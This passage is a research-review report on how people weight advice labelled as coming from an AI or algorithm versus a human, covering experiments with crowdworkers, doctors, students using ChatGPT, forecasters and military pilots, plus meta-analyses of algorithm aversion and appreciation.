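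Disagreement mattered a great deal here too. When participants had put the probability at 10 per cent or less and the assistant said "over", their average estimate rose from 2.5 to 31.8 per cent. When the assistant confirmed an estimate near either end of the scale, participants moved it by less than one percentage point on average. This fits with what the crowdworkers did when the advice agreed with them. It also gives some reason to think that large shifts towards a computer's advice come mostly from people it contradicts, but the experiment had no human advisor, so the pattern could be just as strong for advice from people. Half the participants received details of the assistant's accuracy and half received none, and the two groups revised their estimates similarly.

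They also object to relabelling advice. Researchers can show people identical advice from both sources only if they misstate where it came from or pick human advisors who happen to agree with the AI. Advisors chosen that way aren't typical. In their own data, participants' first judgments of "over" or "under" matched the assistant's in only 62.5 per cent of cases, so a real person's advice would often have differed.

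The crowdworkers had the opposite mismatch, because their "AI" advice was the average opinion of about 50 people. A real program might have been wrong on paintings that most people get right, and participants might have trusted it less after seeing such mistakes. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how people would weight advice that actually came from a program and a group of peers.

### Physicians

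Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 37 practising dermatologists, because crowdworkers have little at stake in whether a painting is Baroque. The dermatologists looked at photographs of skin lesions and decided whether to biopsy them. This time the advice came from an image-recognition model that the researchers had trained, and it was right in 83.3 per cent of cases. The human source was again an unnamed person, although the researchers point out that doctors normally get advice from colleagues they know and trust.

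The dermatologists changed 29.7 per cent of their answers under the AI label and 29.8 per cent under the human label. Their accuracy rose from 67.6 to 74.0 per cent with the AI label and from 67.9 to 74.2 per cent with the human one. These similar results suggest, but don't establish, that dermatologists don't care where advice comes from.

The sample is much too small for that. In the researchers' model, the AI label had a coefficient of 0.143 on the odds of changing an answer, with a standard error of 0.602. (The paper gives these as "0.143 +/- 0.602", and its statements about which results are significant imply that the second number is a standard error.) The 95 per cent interval is therefore

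0.143 ± 1.96 × 0.602, or from about −1.04 to 1.32.

The coefficient is on a logarithmic scale. Converted back, the interval means that the AI label could multiply the odds of a change by anything from 0.35 to 3.75. If dermatologists really do change 29.8 per cent of their answers after human advice, the odds are 0.42. Multiplying by 0.35 gives odds of about 0.15, or a rate of 13 per cent, and multiplying by 3.75 gives about 1.59, or 61 per cent. The calculation is rough, because the model also adjusts for factors such as confidence and years of experience. But it shows that dermatologists in general might change their answers roughly half as often for an AI as for a person, or twice as often, and a sample of 37 could still produce two nearly equal percentages by chance.

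*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), published the year before, reported a larger experiment with doctors. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it. All worked at hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but about half the doctors were told that theirs came from an AI system, and the rest that theirs came from an experienced radiologist. The human source was therefore an expert they didn't know. The researchers gave each doctor six correct suggestions and two wrong ones, and chose at random which cases got the wrong ones.

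The physicians saw the advice along with the X-ray, before making their own diagnosis, so the experiment could not measure weight of advice. The researchers instead compared how highly the physicians rated the advice and how often their final diagnosis was correct.

The radiologists rated the same advice 0.53 points lower when it carried the AI label. This was about half the 1.00 point they took off for wrong advice. The other physicians rated AI advice 0.22 points lower, which was not statistically significant. The label had no detectable effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group. The radiologists apparently thought less of the AI's advice but used it about as much. The meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation* found the reverse pattern on average. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a clinical decision, or that the ratings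 didn't reflect what the radiologists really thought.

Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate under both labels. Radiologists' diagnoses were 40 per cent more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and those of the other physicians were 38 per cent more accurate. Among radiologists, 28 per cent misdiagnosed both of the cases in which they got wrong advice, and 28 per cent got both right. Among the other physicians, 42 per cent misdiagnosed both and 17 per cent got both right. Wrong advice was especially harmful to accuracy when the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places that readers of X-rays are known to overlook. Physicians were less sure of their diagnoses when these were wrong.

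All the physicians got advice on every case, so these figures compare wrong advice with correct advice. They don't measure how many of the mistakes the physicians would have made unaided. Because the cases varied in difficulty, some physicians who got both cases wrong might have done so without advice.

Physicians did about as badly when they thought a wrong diagnosis came from an experienced radiologist as when they thought it came from an AI system. Their failure to check the AI's advice, which looks like a textbook case of automation bias, may therefore have had less to do with the computer than with seeing an answer before they had looked for one. Gaube and colleagues note that physicians usually ask a colleague only after reviewing the case themselves, whereas software can show its answer from the start. If seeing the answer first is the problem, a hospital that replaced the software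 with a second doctor's opinion, shown at the same moment, shouldn't expect to catch many more errors.

The estimates of the label's effect are more precise than those for the dermatologists. But for both groups of physicians, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly no effect to a doubling of the odds of a correct diagnosis, which would matter to patients.

### A forecasting game with a human expert

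The most recent experiment of this kind, in Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), measured the weight of advice directly and used a human expert. As part of a university course, 69 participants played city managers. They forecast figures such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme, saw a numerical recommendation and forecast again. Depending on the round, the recommendation came from the city's own decision-support system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a professional human advisor.

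The researchers use "personal AI" to mean assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so this experiment comes closer to language models than the others do. However, it didn't use a language model. The researchers fixed every recommendation in advance, and participants saw only a number with a description of its source. They couldn't ask the assistant for its reasons or argue with it, as they could with a real one.

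Each source gave advice in two rounds. Liu and Sinchaisri summarised how much participants relied on it in two ways:

| Stated source | Fitted weight | 95% interval | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.36 to 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.71 | 0.44 |

The sources rank in opposite orders on the two measures. Participants relied most on the enterprise AI by the fitted weight and most on the human expert by the average weight of advice, though all three averages are close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across earlier research.

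The two measures give different results because they count rounds differently. The average weight of advice counts each of a participant's rounds equally. The fitted weight is the single number that best predicts all the revisions together, and it counts each round in proportion to the square of the distance between the first forecast and the advice. Suppose a participant starts 10 units from the advice in one round and moves 0.2 of the way toward it, then starts 100 units away in another and moves 0.7 of the way. Her average weight is 0.45, but her fitted weight is (100 × 0.2 + 10,000 × 0.7) / 10,100, or about 0.70, because the second round counts a hundred times as much as the first. The fitted weight for the enterprise AI is probably higher because participants moved a long way toward its advice in a few rounds where their first forecasts were far from it.

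None of the differences is clear enough to support a ranking. On average, participants weighted the enterprise AI 0.056 less than the human expert (p = 0.178) and the personal AI 0.028 less (p = 0.478). The intervals around the fitted weights are more than 0.3 wide and overlap almost completely. A few participants could also shift the results. When the researchers added five people they left out of the main analysis, the fitted weight for the enterprise AI rose from 0.65 to 0.70.

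Liu and Sinchaisri say that these comparisons neither establish that the weights are equal nor isolate the label's effect. Each source advised on different forecasting questions, and every participant met the sources in the same order. The expert appeared only in the fifth and sixth rounds, after participants had seen the correct answers to four rounds with computer advice. Participants had also practised with both AI systems but never with the expert. If the expert's questions were harder, or if participants had learned that the recommendations were usually helpful, they would have given the expert more weight regardless of the label. The same influences could also have hidden a real preference for one source.

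In two further rounds, participants saw recommendations from both AI systems at once. The fitted weights were 0.37 for the enterprise AI, 0.28 for the personal AI and 0.35 for the participant's own first forecast. Participants weighted their own forecast as heavily as when they saw only the enterprise AI's recommendation, so the weight they gave the personal AI seems to have come out of the enterprise AI's share. The researchers never showed the human expert's recommendation alongside an AI system's, so we can't tell from this experiment which one people would follow when the two disagree.

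All these weights are for advice that appeared on the screen automatically. In later rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see what the personal AI recommended. They saw the advice in 50.7 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6 per cent when it had ten. Some didn't try, and others typed too slowly or made a mistake. Twenty of the 69 participants never saw the personal AI's advice in any of these ten rounds. A source that people weight heavily once they see it may have little influence if it takes effort to consult. The human expert's advice never required a code, so the experiment can't show whether people would go to more trouble to hear from a person.

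## When does the computer or the person get more weight?

Unlike the crowdworkers in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people who see a risk score or a forecast at work often don't know how accurate it is, so they have to rely on what they already believe about software and about people. In experiments where participants have to do the same, they often give the two sources clearly different weights. Which source gets more weight depends on the task and on which human the researchers chose for the comparison.

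### Algorithms against strangers

In the body-weight experiment by Logg and colleagues (2019), people gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and the average of earlier participants' estimates a weight of 0.30. The same series of experiments includes four more such comparisons.

| What participants estimated | Human source | Weight, human label | Weight, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A song's rank in next week's chart | 275 earlier participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
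| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 48 earlier participants | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Body weight from a photograph | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A visual estimate, with the number of people behind the advice stated | One participant picked at random from 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

The gaps run from 0.10 to 0.16 and are about as large against a crowd as against one person.

The dating task produced the most surprising of these results. Participants read a description of a woman called Julia or a man called Mike and saw a photograph of a possible date. They then predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person, and how much they would enjoy dinner together. Logg and colleagues picked this task because it was the most subjective one they could think of. They also asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and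 decision making, to predict the result, with a chance of winning 100 dollars for accuracy. On average, the researchers expected the human advice to get 0.14 more weight, but the algorithm's advice got about 0.12 more.

The last row of the table shows that people can favour an algorithm and still use it too little. By the usual standard, participants should have moved halfway towards the one person's estimate. Logg and colleagues argue that they should have moved all the way to the algorithm's estimate, because a participant's own guess adds almost nothing to an average of 314 guesses. Participants fell short of the best weight by 0.26 for the person (0.50 − 0.24) and by 0.66 for the algorithm (1 − 0.34). They showed appreciation in the sense that they gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but anyone who compared their trust with the algorithm's accuracy would call the result aversion.

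Darrah and colleagues also found algorithm appreciation in their two 2026 studies. They had set out to test whether combining human and algorithmic advice into a hybrid would reduce algorithm aversion, but people gave the hybrid no more weight than the algorithm alone. They conclude that people discount advice less when they believe an algorithm produced at least part of it. Their conference abstract reports the direction of the effect but not its size.

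### Harder questions

People might rely on a computer mainly when they can't do the task themselves. Bogert and colleagues tested this by varying the difficulty of their crowd photographs. In all three experiments, the extra weight people gave the algorithm over the average guess of 5,000 people was larger for the difficult photographs, by just under 0.04 each time.

That increase is small compared with the effect of difficulty on advice in general. In the first experiment, participants gave the crowd's advice 0.132 more weight on difficult photographs than on easy ones. Labelling the advice as an algorithm's made the rise about a quarter larger, at 0.132 + 0.036, or about 0.17. In the second experiment, the algorithm had a clear lead only on the difficult photographs, of about 0.065. A caseworker would probably give any score more weight when the file is long and contradictory than when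 it is simple, and somewhat more still if the score came from software.

In the first two experiments, the advice was always correct. In the third, half of it was twice the true number. Participants gave bad advice less weight than correct advice under both labels, but the drop was larger for the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). The estimates still imply that they gave the algorithm's bad advice slightly more weight than the crowd's, because they gave the algorithm more weight to begin with.

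Other evidence on difficulty is less consistent. Logg and colleagues asked participants how hard they found the body-weight task, and the answers didn't predict how much weight they gave either source. Everyone judged the same photograph, though, so the answers mostly reflect differences between people. Bogert and colleagues controlled the difficulty themselves, which makes theirs the better test, but they also cite an earlier study in which people relied less on algorithms as a task became harder.

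The algorithm label also had an effect that the weight of advice doesn't measure. Over the whole first experiment, participants given the algorithm's advice were more confident in their own first guesses and spent slightly less time on each photograph than those given the crowd's advice. Neither difference was present on the first photograph, before anyone had seen any advice. The difference in time is barely significant, but the pattern fits the idea that people put less effort into a first answer once they know a computer's advice is coming. If reviewers in an office did the same, their own judgment would be weaker even before they gave any weight to the software's advice.

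### ChatGPT, fellow students and linguists

In most of these experiments, the label on the computer's advice was little more than "an algorithm". Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, used real advice from a language model. In 2023 and 2024, they asked 87 students at the University of Osaka to read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some of the articles, an older language model (GPT-2) had written others, and the rest began with human text and ended with machine text. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw advice and estimated again. One group saw estimates from ChatGPT (GPT-4). The other saw estimates from fellow students in the same session, with a new one drawn at random for each article.

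The students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of 0.592 and their peers' advice 0.326. This gap of 0.27 is nearly twice the gap Logg and colleagues found for body weight. Accuracy can hardly justify the gap, because ChatGPT's estimates were off by 27.9 points on average and the peers' by 28.1. The students' own first answers were about as accurate as either, so a weight near 0.5 would have suited both sources, but they gave ChatGPT a little more and their peers much less.

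In 2025, Fu and Hanaki tested whether students held back from copying people in the same room by showing a new group the answers that students had given in the earlier sessions. The new group gave those answers a weight of 0.322, almost the same as before. These students were all anonymous, so the comparison doesn't show how much weight participants would give a classmate whose judgment they knew.

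In the same round of sessions, Fu and Hanaki gave a second new group of students advice from academic linguists and a third group advice from ChatGPT. The students gave the linguists' advice a weight of 0.551 and ChatGPT's 0.505, a statistically significant difference. So on the same task, in the same laboratory and year, students showed strong appreciation of ChatGPT compared with another student and mild aversion to it compared with an expert. The linguists' estimates were, if anything, slightly less accurate than ChatGPT's. The linguists weren't paid for accuracy, but the students didn't know that.

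Students gave ChatGPT's advice less weight in 2025 than in the earlier sessions (0.505 compared with 0.592). Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI detection had changed over time. But the share of students who expected AI to do better than humans at the task did not differ significantly between the two rounds, which counts against that explanation. The researchers had also moved the survey about beliefs from after the task to before it. With only about 45 students in each group, some of the drop may be due to chance.

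### Expertise and confidence

In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants estimated how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before seeing any data, they chose whose estimate would decide their bonus. When the choice was between a statistical model and another participant, 88 per cent chose the model, compared with 66 per cent when the choice was between the model and themselves.

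Participants in the two groups were about equally confident in the model. Their choices differed because they had more confidence in their own estimates than in another participant's. A manager who sees staff override software might blame algorithm aversion when the staff would have overridden a colleague just as readily. The 88 per cent figure also needs some caution, because participants read that "thoughtful analysts" had built a "sophisticated model" but were given no similar endorsement of the other participant.

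Professionals may discount advice whether it comes from a computer or a person. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in national security for the United States government with 301 members of the public. Both groups guessed the weight of a man in a photograph and gave probabilities for three events in the news, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The human advice was one other person's guess for the photograph and the average forecast from a public forecasting tournament for the news events.

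The public gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the human advice. The professionals gave little weight to either, so the gap between the two was significantly smaller for them. If experienced reviewers treat software and colleagues alike, it could be because they hardly listen to either.

With human advice, the professionals forecast about as accurately as the public, but with the algorithm's advice they were less accurate than the public because they used less of it. This finding is based on only three events, and the algorithm's advice was poor on at least one. It gave a 12 per cent chance that sanctions would be imposed over a cyber attack before the end of 2016, and they were imposed on 29 December. Anyone who ignored that advice was probably better off. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since all but three of the professionals were men and they were on average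 seven years older than the public sample.

The label also had no detectable effect on the decisions of the doctors studied by Vodrahalli and colleagues and by Gaube and colleagues, but those doctors did respond to advice. Professionals may therefore ignore the label for different reasons, and in some settings they follow advice from both sources.

### Where people prefer a human

The best evidence for a human advantage comes from meta-analyses of preferences. In one, which the American Marketing Association summarises, people preferred human advice when they had to act on it but not when they only judged its content. For example, they were more likely to adopt a health plan when a human recommended it, because they attributed empathy to the human and trusted them more, but they rated an AI system's plan just as highly when they didn't have to act on it.

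Perhaps people can recognise good advice from a machine and still not want to act on it. Misjudging advice in a survey has no consequences for them, but someone who follows a health plan lives with the result, and may want a plan from a person who understood their situation and can answer for the advice. This also fits the finding that the preference for humans weakened when the decision had little personal relevance.

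The implication for a reviewer is less clear. The caseworker is a decision-maker because she has to act, but the visit happens to another family, so the decision is less personal for her than for the parents. The meta-analysis doesn't separate acting from being affected, and in human review the person who acts is usually not the person affected.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer research with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans, by 0.21 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.21). If responses follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of responses to the human are more favourable than the average response to the AI, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference.

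Responses varied widely around this average. *Not all AI is created equal* found the strongest aversion to robots and other AI with a body, and weaker aversion to AI assistants and plain algorithms. People objected more to AI in transport and public safety than in business and management. The aversion has also shrunk over time, especially in judgments of competence and performance, and approached zero in the most recent years. Only 67 of the 440 effects came from measures of behaviour.

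The effects were also smaller in more realistic studies, so a strong aversion to computers in a hypothetical medical scenario may not carry over to a clinic. This is compatible with the finding that people prefer humans more when a decision matters to them, even though real decisions usually matter more than imaginary ones. A study can involve a realistic but trivial purchase, or ask people to imagine having cancer.

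### Capability and personalization

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, Qin, Lu and colleagues propose a capability–personalization framework to explain why people favour the computer in some experiments and the human in others. People appreciate AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and don't think the task requires attention to an individual's circumstances. Otherwise, they show aversion.

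They tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, and coders rated each kind for how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment the decision seemed to need. When both conditions held, the average effect was 0.27 in favour of AI. Otherwise it was 0.50 in favour of humans. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation* gives the four combinations separately, here after the removal of eight outliers:

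| Does AI seem more capable? | Does the task seem to need personal treatment? | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 |
| No | No | −0.47 |

The second row shows how this account differs from the simpler idea that people follow whichever source they think is better. Coders judged AI to be the more capable source in those decisions, yet people still preferred a human. Qin and colleagues also tested whether the distinction between analytical and emotional tasks would predict appreciation equally well. None of the combinations they tried with these ratings was a significant predictor.

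The framework predicts averages much better than it predicts single studies. For the first row, four out of five new studies should fall between −0.14 and 0.67 (the 80 per cent prediction interval), so some will find aversion even when both conditions hold. The pool of studies is also broad, including the experiments of Logg and colleagues and of Vodrahalli and colleagues alongside research on restaurant robots, self-driving cars, job interviews and machine-written news. None of the articles is more recent than 2022, and ChatGPT only came out in November of that year.

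Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's, with a d of 0.42 for judgments of body weight and 0.44 for dating. These gaps are larger than might be expected from this pool, where appreciation of algorithms was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Weight of advice measures behaviour, so the algorithm's advantage on that measure might be expected to be smaller than 0.27.

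The framework predicts appreciation when the task is counting faces in a crowd, because most people would expect software to count better than they do, and a photograph of strangers has no personal circumstances to consider. Bogert and colleagues found that result. The effect of difficulty also fits the framework. Anyone can count six faces, so software has little to add, but its advantage seems larger when there are several hundred. However, the human advice was the average of 5,000 guesses, and it is unclear from the framework whether people would compare the software with that group or with an ordinary person.

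An experiment by Promberger and Baron (2006), which Logg and colleagues describe, tests the other half of the account with a medical choice. Participants imagined being patients who had received a recommendation about an operation. They followed it more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. The framework predicts this, but so do other explanations. In 2006, people may have thought doctors were better at the job, in which case capability is enough to explain the result. The human was also an expert, so participants may have been responding to the profession more than to the fact that a human gave the advice.

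The framework also predicts that the people who use a program and the people it evaluates can disagree about whether to accept it. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of a recruiter who regards sorting applications as impersonal work that AI does well, while the applicants think their own cases deserve a human reader. By the same reasoning, a patient could resist a program that reads skin photographs while the dermatologist accepts it. The dermatologists' similar response to both labels is compatible with this, although there were only 37 of them. If the prediction holds, surveys of the public are a poor guide to how reviewers will treat a recommendation.

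The dating task is harder to explain. Whether Julia would enjoy dinner with a particular man seems to depend on her as an individual, and few people would expect a program to understand attraction better than other people do. On that reading, neither condition holds, yet participants gave the algorithm more weight. But they were predicting a stranger's tastes, so perhaps their own uniqueness wasn't at stake. How well the two conditions explain the result therefore depends on how the task is classified. The coders' ratings are also a proxy for what participants believed, and Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people doing the same task often disagreed about which source was better at it. In MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), Lu says the two conditions capture much of what shapes people's preferences but aren't the only things that matter.

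### Averages that hide a difference

If some tasks favour the computer and others the human, a researcher who combines them can find equality where there is none. Suppose a review pools the two kinds of task in *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, with 65 per cent of the effects from tasks that meet both conditions and 35 per cent from the rest. The average is

0.65 × 0.27 − 0.35 × 0.50 = 0.0005,

which is practically zero. The review would report that people have no preference between AI and humans, although they had one on both kinds of task. With the proportions reversed, it would report a d of about −0.23 and conclude that people are averse to AI. The participants would have behaved in the same way in both reviews. Only the researchers' choice of tasks would differ.

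This is a reason not to read the consumer average of −0.21 as a general human attitude towards AI. It also makes the trend towards zero harder to interpret. People may have become more comfortable with AI, but the average would also have moved towards zero if researchers had switched from studying robots to studying chatbots, even if nobody's attitude had changed. Opposite differences can also cancel out within one experiment, as when people followed the AI on paintings and their peers on sarcasm. An average near zero therefore shows equal weighting only if the difference is also close to zero in each task.

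### Preferring a source and giving it weight

Most of the evidence that people favour human advice comes from their preferences, while most of the evidence that they favour the computer's comes from the weight they give it. A strong preference can go with a tiny difference in weight. Suppose the caseworker's estimates are typically off by 20 points, her colleague's by 10 and the software's by 9, that their errors are independent, and that she knows all this. If she can consult only one of them and cares only about accuracy, she should always choose the software. By the formula for the best weight, she should give the software's advice a weight of 400 / (400 + 81), or 0.83, and would give her colleague's 0.80. Her choices would show a 100 per cent preference for the software, but the weights would differ by only 0.03.

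Data from Logg and colleagues show something similar. In one condition of the body-weight experiment, 52 participants chose whether to hear from an algorithm or from another participant, and 39 chose the algorithm. They gave its advice a weight of 0.52, while the 13 who chose the person gave that person's advice a weight of 0.41. The difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 13 people in one group, only a very large difference would have been. Participants also chose their own advisor, so the comparison can't show how much weight they would have given the other advisor's advice.

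Conversely, someone may have no general preference and still weight two sources very differently on a particular question. The preference for human advice in the meta-analyses therefore doesn't contradict the higher weights for algorithms. The tasks also differed. Most people who preferred a human were making a decision, such as choosing a treatment or a purchase, whereas most who gave the algorithm more weight were estimating a quantity with a correct answer. An experiment could separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the task by giving people numerical advice about their own health under both human and algorithm labels, then measuring both preference and weight.

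### When the advice itself differs

ChatGPT and the fellow students each gave their own estimates, so the gap of 0.27 between them reflects differences in the advice as well as in its label. A label experiment would have separated the two. Fu and Hanaki tried to do this with a statistical model that accounts for how far the advice was from the first answer. When the advice was further away, students were more likely to change their answer but moved a smaller share of the distance. Even after this adjustment, the source of the advice affected both whether students changed their answer and what share of the distance they moved. Vodrahalli and colleagues had detected a difference only in whether people changed their answer.

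How much extra weight helps also depends on how good the advice is. The students gave ChatGPT's advice 1.8 times the weight of their peers' advice but ended up less than one percentage point more accurate, at 73.4 per cent compared with 72.7. ChatGPT's estimates were hardly better than the peers', so relying on them more could do little good. When ChatGPT's advice was poor, students who received it were less likely to improve than students who received equally poor advice from a peer, as one would expect if they followed it more closely.

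In nearly all these experiments, the advisor gave only a number. A language model can also explain its answer, respond to objections and keep arguing. Earlier comparisons of language models with human persuaders gave inconsistent results. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

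These studies measured changed opinions and donations rather than the weight given to advice, and they involved debaters and canvassers rather than colleagues, so their results can't be added to the table of weights. They do suggest that label experiments leave out a large part of what a modern system can do, because a label can only change what people expect of advice before they consider it, and a system that argues for its advice can also change what they think of it afterwards. A caseworker who gives a score of 70 a weight of 0.4 when it appears alone on her screen might move considerably further toward the score if she asked the software why it was so high and got a persuasive answer, even if the answer was wrong.

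## Does it matter that the human advisor is a teammate?

In the comparisons so far, the human advisor was a stranger, a crowd or an expert whom participants knew only by a title. By contrast, the caseworker shares a goal with the colleague whose name appears under the score, and their manager may judge them on the same results. She has worked with him before, so she knows roughly how often he is right. They also answer to each other, so she may have to explain why she overruled him. And she can ask him why he put the score at 70.

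These features can raise or lower the weight a person gives a teammate's advice. A shared goal gives her less reason to suspect him, and his reasons may persuade her when a number alone would not. Having to face him may also make her defer when she should not. But she can learn from working with him that he exaggerates, and then give his advice less weight.

### Putting a computer on the team

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Stanford researchers Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) tried to make a person and a computer into a team using little more than instructions. They asked 56 undergraduates to rank 12 items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by how useful each would be for surviving in a desert. Each student then saw a computer's ranking, exchanged typed comments with the computer about every item and ranked the items again. The program derived its ranking from the student's own, for example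 by moving an item from second place to fifth, so every student faced the same amount of disagreement. Its comments were identical for everyone.

The researchers varied two parts of team membership separately. They told half the students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Within each half, some students heard that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest heard that they would be evaluated only on their own work.

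The shared evaluation changed everything the researchers measured. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, saw the computer as more similar to themselves, and described themselves as more cooperative and more open to influence. They also rated the same comments as friendlier and better, and their final rankings were closer to the computer's. The test statistic for the rankings (F = 10.80) implies a large difference between the groups, about 0.9 standard deviations. The paper doesn't report average rankings, so this difference can't be converted into a weight of advice.

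The team name had no detectable effect on any measure. With 28 students under each name, however, the result for conformity is compatible with an effect of about half a standard deviation. Nass and colleagues are therefore too confident when they argue, from test statistics for the name that were all below 1, that the small sample can't explain the lack of a detectable effect. Xu and Lombard (2017), in *Persuasive computing*, found that sharing a colour with several computer agents did lead people to identify with them as a group, and that this identification influenced how much they conformed.

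No student in the 1996 experiment had a human partner. Nass and colleagues conclude that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with a person because their results point in the same direction as earlier research on human groups. The experiment can't show whether a shared evaluation moves people as far towards a computer's ranking as towards a person's.

A less social explanation is that students who learn that their evaluation depends on a computer may infer that the experimenters think it is competent, and so reasonably give its advice more weight. Either way, if an office assesses caseworkers and their software on one combined record, the caseworkers might move further towards the software's scores, even if the scores are no better than before.

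### Do people apply social rules to computers?

Nass and colleagues present their experiment as support for a broader claim, usually summarised as "computers are social actors", that people apply to computers the rules they learned for dealing with other people, although they know that a computer doesn't warrant it. In another of the group's experiments, people judged a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for their opinion than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. Nass and Moon, in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), attribute this behaviour to overlearned habits, such as politeness and reciprocity, that people apply without thinking. They reject the explanation that people think of the computer as human.

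If the claim is right, it is a reason to expect people to weight computer and human advice similarly. A caseworker who falls back on her usual office habits when a program answers her in sentences might weigh its suggestion much as she would a colleague's.

A serious objection is that the habit of treating computers like people may have faded. When researchers repeated early experiments of this kind about 30 years later, people no longer responded to desktop computers as they had in the 1990s. Computers were fairly new to most people then, so they may have applied the rules they used with each other because they had no others. People who have used computers since childhood may have learned separate rules for them. The newer results don't settle how people treat a language model, which converses far more like a person than a 1996 workstation did.

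The claim also concerns which rules people apply, not how strongly they apply them, so someone can be polite to a program and still trust it less than a colleague. Xu and Lombard found that users' trust in the computer agents, and compliance with them, depended on how much the agents felt like real humans to them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a habit that works the same way for everyone.

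### When a person and a computer disagree

In 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide. Automated systems on board instructed one crew to descend and the other to climb. The crew instructed to climb instead obeyed an air traffic controller who told them to descend, and the planes collided. Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (2016), cite the accident as a reason to study what people do when a human and an automated source conflict.

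The researchers asked 126 students, with an average age of 19, to choose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map showed where bombs had gone off before and which areas the enemy held, and it implicitly favoured one of the three routes. In a video of about 30 seconds, an intelligence officer recommended another. The researchers gave no reliability figure for either source.

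Slightly more students followed the officer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each student made only one choice, so the experiment was not very sensitive. Being human was also not the only difference between the officer and the map, because the officer explained a recommendation aloud while the map left students to work it out. Pearson and colleagues concede that the map is not true automation because it doesn't take over any of the task.

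Students who felt the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, and those who found the task more demanding trusted the map less. In an earlier experiment with 40 people on a similar task, Lyons and Stokes had found that people relied more on the automated source when the risk was higher. Pearson and colleagues question whether the human source in that experiment gave consistent advice. Lyons and Stokes also varied the risk themselves, whereas Pearson and colleagues only asked students how risky the task felt, after they had made their choice.

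Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024), in *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* ("Trust and automation bias"), suggest that differences between the participants may explain the conflict, because those in the earlier experiment came from an air base and averaged 36 years old. They tested this with 37 student pilots in the French military and 37 operational pilots and navigators who had flown real missions supporting ground troops. All were men.

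On each of 64 trials, participants saw two satellite images of possible targets, one from a soldier who guides aircraft from the ground and one from an autonomous drone with AI. The images showed different places, but both fitted the description of the target. Participants had five seconds to pick one. A reliability of 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent appeared beside each source, and every combination appeared equally often.

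| More reliable source | Student pilots choosing the human | Operational crew choosing the human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 76% | 89% |
| Neither | 60% | 71% |
| AI | 37% | 28% |

When the human and the computer had the same stated reliability, the operational crew clearly favoured the human. The student pilots leaned the same way, but their result was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Whether the stated reliability was 20 or 90 per cent made no detectable difference. Marchand and colleagues had predicted the opposite preference for the operational crew, because they expected older and more experienced people to overestimate what automation can do.

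Because they preferred the human, operational crew chose the less reliable source in 28 per cent of trials when that source was the human, but in only 11 per cent when it was the AI. But experience doesn't seem simply to make people favour humans. The operational crew followed the more reliable source more often than the students did, whether it was the human or the AI, and when the sources were equally reliable, the gap between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.08).

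Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent, but they count a preference for an automated source over a human one as automation bias. In this report's terms, they found no algorithm appreciation. Their experiment can't show whether participants would have followed the AI instead of checking it, because participants had only five seconds, which is too short to check much.

The soldier on the ground is the advisor most like a teammate in these experiments, at least for crew who had worked with people in that role. They knew what such a soldier can see and what he risks if the bomb lands in the wrong place, whereas the drone belonged to a future combat system. A figure of 70 per cent may have meant more to them when it described someone whose job they understood. But the operational crew were also 14 years older than the students on average, so we can't attribute their preference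 to working experience alone.

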